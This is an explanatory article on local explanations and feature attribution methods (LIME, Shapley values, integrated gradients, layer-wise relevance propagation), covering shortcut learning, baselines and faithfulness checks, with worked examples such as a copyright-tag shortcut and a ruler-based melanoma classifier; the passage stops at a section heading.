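# Using local explanations to compare how models and people reason

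## Local explanations and why they are compared with human reasons

A local explanation describes what a single decision of a machine-learning model depended on. It may mark the pixels that led a model to label a photograph "horse", or give the income at which a bank's software would have approved a loan it refused. People who build, use or audit models compare these explanations with the reasons a knowledgeable person would give in the same case, because accuracy figures don't show why a model is right or wrong. It can be right for reasons that stop holding outside its training data, or wrong because of a single dependence that someone could remove.

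### The copyright tag

The best-known case involves two image classifiers and PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which software has to recognise twenty kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reported it first, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described it at length. One classifier was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures edges and textures in many small patches of a picture, condenses their statistics into one long list of numbers, and applies a linear rule to the list.

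Over all twenty classes, the network was clearly better, with a mean average precision of 72.12% against the other program's 59.99%. This measure is higher when a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that do not. On horses, the network scored only slightly higher, at 81.60% against 80.45%. From the scores alone, one would conclude that both programs had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

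The researchers then drew a heatmap for each decision using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the model to divide its output score among the pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps put nearly all the weight on the lower left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the benchmark had such a tag, which nobody had noticed in the eight years researchers had been using it.

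To confirm this reading, the team edited the pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph that the Fisher vector classifier had got right, the classifier no longer predicted "horse", while the network's prediction did not change. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the classifier predicted "horse". This kind of edit is called an intervention test. It changes one attribute of the input, holds the rest fixed, and measures how the output changes.

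Four in five horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier also relied on other evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps for horse pictures into clusters and found four patterns. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other features of show jumping, and the last two highlighted the tag in upright and in wide pictures. The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water under them, and treated a shipwreck on dry land as evidence against "boat". The network used similar cues. For aeroplanes, it relied on the strips of padding that software had added to make the pictures square, which tend to be plain blue when the subject is in the sky. People who had examined the heatmaps by eye had missed this cue.

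Lapuschkin and colleagues give several reasons for the difference between the two models. The Fisher vector classifier describes fixed regions of the picture separately, so a mark that always sits in one corner gets its own entries in the classifier's list of features. The benchmark was also small, and the network had first trained on a much larger collection that included classes for zebras and sorrel horses. The finding is still one of the field's standard examples.

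### Why the test score did not show it

Developers ordinarily train a model on part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. This test exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples. It could not expose the classifier's reliance on the tag, because both parts of the data came from the same collection and contained tagged horses. Each tagged test photograph that the classifier labelled "horse" counted as a success.

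For example, in a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A program could sort the pictures by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, and any of these rules would also work on test pictures with the same layout. The network had learned to use position, so it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places.

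Position in that experiment and the tag in the benchmark are both shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably in use. For example, a program that uses grass as a shortcut for recognising cows finds them in pastures but misses one on a beach. Shortcuts are also called "Clever Hans cues", after a horse. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans seemed to understand human language until investigators found that it relied on its questioners' faces and failed when it could not see them.

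Two other cases appear in almost every history of the subject. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on twenty photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. They had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. The network scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems but 0.815 on images from a third (1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance).

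The hospital case is often retold inaccurately. The well-known heatmap, which highlights a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, came from a second network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. Their better evidence about pneumonia came from resampling the data. When pneumonia was equally common at the two training sites, a network scored about the same on X-rays from those sites (0.739) as on X-rays from elsewhere (0.732). When they made the disease 99 times as common at one site as at the other, the score at the training sites rose to as much as 0.899 and the score elsewhere dropped to 0.641.

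The problem also arises before the final test, when developers use a validation set to choose between candidate models. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this set also often contains the same misleading correlation. A developer may then pick the candidate that exploits it best.

### The terms

A model here is a program trained on examples to turn an input into a decision or a score. The Fisher vector classifier, for example, turns a photograph into a score for "horse". An input feature is a part of the input whose influence we can examine, such as a pixel, a word, or a patient's temperature.

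A local explanation concerns one decision. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts from a patient's record that the patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. One kind is an image generated to maximize the model's score for "horse", which gives an idea of the model's typical horse.

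Feature attribution is a form of local explanation that scores each input feature by its influence on the decision. In an example from *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), a model correctly classified a sentence as positive, and the word "memorable" gets a score of 0.48 while "for" gets −0.02. The sign gives the direction of the influence and the size gives its strength, both relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or an average. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

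Zhou and colleagues tested whether such a result can be turned into a general rule. If "memorable" scores 0.48, words that are more positive should score at least as much, but only 3.1% of them did. To get a rule that was right nine times in ten, they had to widen the range of scores to between −0.01 and 1, which means that very positive words seldom count against a positive verdict. A local explanation is evidence about its own case, so supporting a broader claim requires counting how often it holds across many cases.

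A counterfactual is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, for which the model decides differently. The horse photograph without its tag is one example. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. One refusal can have several counterfactuals, since a different change might also have changed the decision. The smallest change is not always the most useful to the applicant, who can do more about their income than their age.

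Papers in this literature often refer to a model's "reasoning". Here the word means only which inputs a decision depends on, and in which direction. It does not imply that the model thinks as people do, or thinks at all. Wachter and colleagues similarly limit a counterfactual to describing how a decision depends on outside facts, without describing the program's internal logic. A counterfactual also does not imply anything about the world. They compare it to a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, because the person would not trust them if the sign were different, but it has no bearing on whether the trust is deserved.

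The human side of the comparison is usually an annotation in which people record what they consider relevant in a case. A radiologist may outline a region of an X-ray, or a reader may underline the words that determine the tone of a review.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers for conflating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model depends on, with plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model's prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

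Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights words in a text to show how much a sensible-looking explanation can differ from the model's actual reasoning. When the model's answer is correct, the system highlights random content words; when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. People who use the system make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. If the system happens to highlight "superb" in a film review, the highlight looks just like a human reason, but it is false as an account of the model's reasoning because the word was chosen at random. The example is extreme, but a milder version is easy to build in practice. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce what people tend to write, with no guarantee that the model it explains works that way.

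An explanation can describe a model correctly even when it looks so odd that a reader might blame the explanation method. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the decisions of a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The words that counted most included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word was an excellent predictor within that collection. On web pages about religion from elsewhere, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, only slightly better than chance. After the researchers removed many such features and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the outside pages.

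Human opinion cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness has to be run on the model itself, for instance by erasing the words the explanation marks as important and seeing whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and will misdescribe the model's behavior on some inputs. There is still no direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary from one task or model to another.

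Researchers should check that an explanation is faithful to the model before comparing it with human reasons. If an unfaithful heatmap happens to match a doctor's outline, people are reassured without good reason, and if it happens to differ, they may try to fix a fault that may not exist. For Jacovi and Goldberg, the worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend, and believes it gives the program's actual grounds.

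### The domain expert and the maintainer

Anyone can see without training that a copyright tag is not a horse, but most cases are harder, and the knowledge they require is usually split between two people. The domain expert knows the subject of the decisions, as a dermatologist knows skin, but may not know machine learning. The maintainer builds, updates or repairs the model.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained to detect the condition may learn to detect the tube instead. A maintainer who sees the heatmap highlight the chest, roughly where it should, has no reason to worry. A radiologist recognises the tube and knows that a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department will not have one yet. More test data might not help the maintainer much, because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes and the shortcut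 could work in all of them.

The radiologist does not know how the developers collected and split the images, whether the heatmap is faithful, what a blank region in it means, or how to change the model. Some of the relevant facts about the data pipeline are hard to find. At one hospital that Zech and colleagues studied, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without error. The researchers found out only later, by going through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's files were stored with inverted colours.

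An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues combined the two roles on an easy subject. They hired people online who had no training in machine learning, showed them explanations of the newsgroup classifier's decisions, and asked which words it should not be using. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to further participants, for three rounds in total. Each finished classifier took about eleven minutes of participants' time, and on average the classifiers did much better on the outside web pages, which the participants had never seen. The method worked because most people know enough about religion to see that "Posting" is irrelevant, but judging explanations for a skin lesion would have required a dermatologist.

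Even an expert's disagreement does not prove the model wrong. Geirhos and colleagues observe that in medicine, people may want a program to improve on human performance rather than copy the human rule. Sometimes nobody knows what a decision should be based on. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences, and explanations of its predictions may point biologists to patterns worth studying.

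The maintainer first computes an explanation for a decision and changes the inputs to check that the explanation describes the model. The maintainer and the domain expert then compare it with the expert's reasons and decide whether any difference is a fault, meaning a dependence that makes the model wrong or unsafe in the conditions where it will be used. If it is, the maintainer changes the data or the training and tests the corrected model on cases where relying on that dependence would give the wrong answer.

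## Computing a feature attribution for one decision

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute a feature attribution. Four come up constantly: LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the heatmaps of the copyright tag. These methods can give different attributions for the same decision, so anyone comparing an attribution with human reasons needs to know what its numbers measure.

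### The ruler example

An invented classifier, small enough to work through by hand, will do for all four. It takes three measurements from a photograph of a skin lesion and computes a score:

z = 2D + B + 3R − 3

D is the darkness of the lesion and B is the irregularity of its border, both between 0 and 1. R is 1 if the photograph contains a ruler and 0 otherwise. The probability of melanoma is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises with the score z. Suppose the classifier learned its large weight for R because doctors tended to place a ruler beside lesions that worried them.

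One photograph has D = 0.5, B = 0.4 and R = 1. Its score is 1.0 + 0.4 + 3 − 3 = 1.4, which gives a melanoma probability of 0.80. Across all photographs, D averages 0.4 and B averages 0.3, and one photograph in four has a ruler, so R averages 0.25. Those averages give a score of −1.15 and a probability of 0.24. The attribution must divide the rise from −1.15 to 1.4 among the three features.

### LIME

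LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in the paper with the husky classifier. It imitates the model with a much simpler one that only has to be right near a single case:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the "superpixels" of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
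2. Make thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. A switched-off word disappears, and a switched-off superpixel turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−distance²/σ²), so that copies close to the original count for more. The number σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear rule that predicts the model's output from which parts are present, using no more than K parts. The coefficients of the rule are the attribution.

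In symbols, the last step looks for the rule g that minimises

Σ π(c) × [f(c) − g(c)]²

where the sum runs over the copies c, f(c) is the model's output, g(c) is the rule's prediction and π(c) is the weight from step 4. The limit of K parts keeps the explanation short enough to read.

The ruler example has only eight combinations of features to try. If switching a feature off means setting it to its average, and LIME's rule may use all three features, LIME applied to the score gives 0.2 for darkness, 0.1 for the border and 2.25 for the ruler. The fit is exact because the score is itself a linear rule. Linear rules rarely fit real models exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is strongly curved even near the case, there may be no linear rule that describes it well. They suggest measuring how well the rule fits the copies and showing the user the result.

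A more basic objection is that σ, K and the form of the weights are matters of judgement, and the coefficients need not add up to the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that one set of weights removes this defect by making the same kind of regression return Shapley values.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised these values in the early 1950s as a way to share a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains them with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the staff arrive one at a time, an employee's contribution is the change in profit when that employee arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

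For a model, the features take the place of the employees and the output takes the place of the profit. Feature i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

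Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so somebody has to decide what "absent" means. In the ruler example, let an absent feature take its average value. Adding the ruler first raises the score from −1.15 to 1.10, and adding it last raises the score from −0.85 to 1.4. The change is 2.25 both times. In a linear score the order never matters, and each feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee also give:

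- darkness: 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2
- border: 1 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.1
- ruler: 3 × (1 − 0.25) = 2.25

The three values add up to 2.55, the whole rise from −1.15 to 1.4. The ruler accounts for 88% of that rise, but a dermatologist would give the ruler no weight.

The order in which features are added matters when they interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two features are both present. The first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders. If a model instead outputs 1 when at least one of the two is present, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each again gets 0.5. The two models therefore have the same attribution for an input with both features, but removing one feature changes the first model's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.

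A feature's Shapley value can even have the wrong sign for predicting what happens when the feature is removed. Lundberg and Lee made up a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1, yet removing either symptom raises the score to 5. When the researchers described the rule to people and asked them to divide the credit between the symptoms, the answers matched Shapley values much better than they matched the rival methods. This is evidence that the values are plausible, but it doesn't mean they predict what an edit would do.

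A mathematical argument for Shapley values is Lundberg and Lee's proof that they are the only additive attributions with three properties: the values add up to the output, a missing feature gets a value of zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof does not determine how to define v(S), however. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, accept that the values are unique once v(S) is fixed, but point out that researchers define it in many ways, with very different results.

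### Integrated gradients

When a model is a smooth function of its inputs, a feature can be scored by its gradient, which is how steeply the output rises as the feature increases slightly. Neural network software computes gradients quickly. The gradient alone makes a poor attribution, because a model's output often levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it caused the entire rise.

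Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the slope along the way. The user chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image, and the software blends it into the real input x in small steps. At each step it computes the slope for every feature. It then averages the slopes and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, so the user can check the arithmetic by summing them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, and they advise taking more steps if it is further off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear.

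The ruler score has the same slope everywhere, so the slope doesn't need to be averaged, and each attribution is the weight times the distance from the baseline. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses the same shortcut for its linear model. With the averages as the baseline, the attributions are again 0.2, 0.1 and 2.25.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions for nonlinear models. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

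### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit j multiplies its inputs xᵢ by weights wᵢⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ called the bias, and passes the total zⱼ through a simple function to the next layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation goes through these layers in reverse. It starts with the output score, calls it "relevance", and hands it down from each unit to the inputs of that unit in proportion to what they contributed. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, write the basic rule as

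Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j and Rᵢ←ⱼ is the part that goes back to input i. An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from all of them. The guiding principle is conservation, meaning that every layer should hold the same total relevance, down to the pixels.

The ruler classifier is a network with a single unit. The rule assigns 1.0 to darkness, 0.4 to the border and 3.0 to the ruler. These add up to 4.4, but the score is 1.4 because the bias contributes −3. In a deep network, the biases of many units add or remove relevance in the same way, so relevance is only approximately conserved unless the user distributes the biases among the inputs.

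The basic rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 500 and −499. Bach and colleagues propose two fixes. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε, which absorbs some of the relevance. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user weight each group. The ruler example gives 0.58, 0.23 and 1.75 with ε = 1, and 0.32, 0.13 and 0.95 with an alpha-beta rule that counts only positive contributions. The order of the features is the same each time, but this is a single unit, and the effects of the choice of rule accumulate in a deep network. Users often mix the rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon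 rule to the last layer of its networks and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers below. Bach and colleagues describe the method as a set of constraints that several procedures can satisfy, so a reader cannot reproduce a heatmap from the statement "we used relevance propagation" alone.

A more serious problem with relevance propagation is that it can explain two networks differently even when they give the same output for every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair. This is a drawback for a maintainer who wants to know how the output depends on the input, and some fast approximations to Shapley values share it. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a network that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. Each feature should get a third of the credit. Deep SHAP, which works through a network layer by layer, gives a half to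 one feature and a quarter to each of the others, and which feature gets the half depends on which pair the network multiplies first.

### The baseline

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works and concluded that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". In a comparison they cite, Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of the disagreement comes from settings that papers often don't report, most importantly the baseline.

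The ruler example shows how much depends on it. These are the Shapley values for the same photograph and the same classifier:

| What is explained, and against what | Darkness | Border | Ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, against the averages | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Score, against zero for all three | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Score, against an average lesion with a ruler | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
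| Probability, against the averages | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.507 | 0.562 |

In the third row, the ruler's attribution is zero, as the dermatologist would want, but the classifier hasn't improved. The attribution is zero because the baseline also contains a ruler, and a feature that is the same in the input and the baseline cannot be credited with the difference in the classifier's output.

This often happens with images. Black is a common baseline, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the black pixels of a black camera then get no credit for the decision "camera", though they very likely contributed to it. A black baseline is a particularly poor choice for images of skin lesions, where darkness can be a warning sign. Zero can also be an arbitrary baseline for tabular data. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender.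 With a zero baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though the models are equivalent and the man is the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero, but not every problem has one. An average input avoids the coding problem, but it may describe something that doesn't exist, such as a quarter of a ruler. The usual solution is to compute attributions against many real examples and average the results. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) does this for integrated gradients, so that no pixel value is unimportant by definition. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that for a linear model, a single average baseline gives the same result.

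Experiments don't settle which baseline is right. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), the choice of baseline made a large difference to integrated gradients, which scored 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with the mean colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the picture, on a measure of attribution quality where higher is better. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that simulate physical systems, found no meaningful difference in measured faithfulness between a zero baseline and a mean baseline. It still tells users to report the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered, and the resulting maps may not resemble each other.

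Choosing the baseline to fit the question makes more sense. To learn why an older man's predicted risk of death is high for his age and sex, Chen and colleagues would compare him with other older men. For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age and anything else the applicant cannot change, so that all the attribution goes to features the applicant can change. A maintainer checking the ruler classifier for shortcuts needs baselines without a ruler.

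LIME has a form of the same problem, because it has to replace the parts of the input it removes. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan in which a network correctly detects a tumour. When they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour and left the tumour visible, the network switched to "healthy", because it had not trained on scans with missing patches. A method that measures importance by blacking out patches would wrongly treat the irrelevant patches as important to the diagnosis. The researchers got better attributions from LIME and SHAP by adding a small correction to the network's outputs, without retraining the network.

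### The score or the probability

The last row of the table gives attributions for the probability of melanoma instead of the score. The ruler still contributes the most, accounting for 0.507 of the 0.562 rise. Integrated gradients matched the Shapley values exactly for the score, but for the probability it gives 0.044, 0.022 and 0.496.

The choice matters more when the model is already confident. Adding 2.25 to a score of −1.15 raises the probability from 0.24 to 0.75, but adding it to a score of 4 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. A ruler in the second photograph would therefore look nearly irrelevant if we explained the probability, though it adds as much to the score as before. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) addresses this problem in decision models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95 by converting the probability p into log-odds,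 log(p/(1 − p)), and explaining those. In the ruler example, the log-odds are the score z. The conversion requires no access to the model's internals and no extra runs.

Log-odds are the better choice for finding out what a model relies on, while probability suits someone who wants to know what changed the probability they were shown. The choice also affects how well some methods work. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested attributions on image classifiers with planted triggers and found that methods in the integrated-gradients family did better when explaining scores than probabilities, while the performance of simpler gradient methods fluctuated between the two.

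### Groups, correlated features and signs

A photograph has too many pixels for a person to judge one by one, so most methods group them at some stage, and grouping can change the total credit a set of features gets. In the product of three features, each gets a third of the credit, so the first two get two thirds together. If those two are treated as a single feature, the pair gets only half. With LIME, the borders of the superpixels also matter, because if one superpixel contains both the end of the ruler and the edge of the lesion, no attribution can separate their effects.

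When features are correlated, their attributions depend on what "absent" means. Suppose doctors either use a ruler and mark the skin with a pen or do neither, and the ruler classifier ignores pen marks. Marginal Shapley values give an absent feature values from other photographs, regardless of what else is in this one, so the pen mark gets 0 and the ruler gets 2.25. Conditional Shapley values fill in what is likely given the features already present. A pen mark then guarantees a ruler, so the two are interchangeable and get 1.125 each.

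Sundararajan and Najmi computed conditional Shapley values for a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten variables, and the other seven received credit too. They worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden variable. Chen and colleagues note that the conditional version can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates, but they recommend the marginal version for debugging. With the conditional version, a maintainer repairing the ruler classifier would waste time on the pen marks. However, the marginal version runs the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a ruler without a pen mark, where the model may behave erratically.

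Many published heatmaps discard the sign of each attribution. In a heatmap of a retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around the rim, and inferred that the network was using the boundary. Without signs, the rim and interior would both have been highlighted, suggesting that the network used the whole lesion. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) averages absolute values to rank electrodes by their importance for detecting depression. This is a reasonable way to find which electrodes matter, but an electrode whose signal counts against depression can rank as high as one whose signal counts for it. If the human annotation records evidence for a diagnosis, comparing it with the model's attributions requires the signs.

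### Which method to use

The choice of method often depends on access to the model. A user who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can use LIME or one of the sampling methods for Shapley values. Both work on text, images and tables. LIME's running time depends mainly on how long the model takes to process all the altered copies of the input. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than 3 seconds on a laptop for 5,000 copies and a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one decision of a large image network. Hardware has improved since, but the ratio still gives an idea of the difference.

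Calculating Shapley values directly requires evaluating every subset of the features, which is 8 subsets for three features and more than a million for twenty. Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms that avoid this. Shapley values work best on tabular data, especially with linear models and decision trees, which have fast, exact algorithms. Images require much more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that a picture of 100 by 100 pixels would take 10,000 runs of the network for just one order of adding the pixels.

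Integrated gradients can explain the same picture in a few hundred steps at most. It needs access to the model's gradients, which rules out decision trees, and it suits neural networks with many continuous inputs. Relevance propagation takes even less computation, only a single backward pass, but the user must have the weights and choose a rule for every type of layer. It doesn't need gradients, so it could also explain the Fisher vector classifier. For a maintainer with full access, running two methods takes little computation, and a disagreement between them is a reason to test the model directly before showing a heatmap to a domain expert.

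### What a heatmap cannot show

A heatmap shows which pixels in a picture influenced the decision, but not which of their properties mattered. In the ruler example, a heatmap would show a bright patch on the ruler and a fainter one on the lesion, but it wouldn't show that the lesion's darkness counted for twice as much as its border irregularity. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro". Because the tone covers the whole picture, no selection of superpixels can express the reason for that classification.

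People viewing a heatmap tend to guess which property of the highlighted area mattered to the model. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained a skin-cancer classifier to resist small disturbances of its input. Its heatmaps highlighted parts of lesions where the colour varied, a common sign of melanoma, and the researchers took this to suggest that the network might have learned to use such signs. It may have, but they made the maps by adding up the absolute attribution values for red, green and blue, so the maps contain no information about colour. The same parts of a lesion may also differ in texture or darkness.

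The locations marked in a heatmap can also be less precise than they look. For classifiers that describe a picture in patches, Bach and colleagues divide the relevance of each patch equally among its pixels, so detail finer than a patch comes from the way patches overlap. They also usually scale each heatmap by its own strongest pixel, which makes a weak decision look as vivid as a strong one. No heatmap shows whether two bright regions work together or whether either would have been enough, so finding that out requires an intervention test.

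## Checking that an attribution describes the model

A maintainer needs to check an attribution against the model before anyone compares it with human reasons. Suppose a heatmap method only marked sharp edges. On a photograph of a skin lesion, it would highlight the lesion's ragged border, and a dermatologist, who also looks at the border, would find that sensible. If the photograph included a ruler, the method would highlight the ruler's markings too, and the dermatologist would suspect the classifier of relying on the ruler. But the heatmap would look the same for a classifier that used neither, so it couldn't show whether the classifier's reasoning matched the dermatologist's. Recent evidence suggests that several popular methods behave more like this edge marker than their users assume.

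### The watermark experiment

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. They prepared three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent logo near the top of the picture, so a network could use this watermark as a shortcut for telling the animals apart. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks.

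The networks trained on confounded pictures learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 on confounded test pictures to 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced pictures scored 0.89 on both. If attributions show what a model has learned, they should differ between the two groups.

To find out, the researchers gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark and applied five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values), relevance propagation with the epsilon rule and with the alpha-beta rule, and deconvolution, an older way of passing signals back through a network. They divided the average attribution of a watermark pixel by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means that the watermarked area got no special attention. These are the ratios for cat pictures with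 a watermark:

| Training pictures | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation, alpha-beta | Deconvolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.38 |
| Balanced | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.36 |
| No watermarks | 2.44 | 3.18 | 1.82 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark regardless of how the network had been trained, and the ratios were highest for networks trained without watermarks. An edge detector, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no network, gave a ratio of 1.79. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the training pictures were confounded or balanced explained 2% or 3%.

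A second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with lightness as the shortcut. The confounded networks' AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures, so they relied heavily on lightness. Yet for four of the five methods, the share of attribution that went to lightness rose with the brightness of the test picture, regardless of how the network was trained. Deconvolution was the one method that reacted to the manipulation only in the confounded networks.

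A highlighted watermark therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut. The copyright-tag finding is well supported because the researchers also erased the tag and pasted it elsewhere.

### Suppressor features

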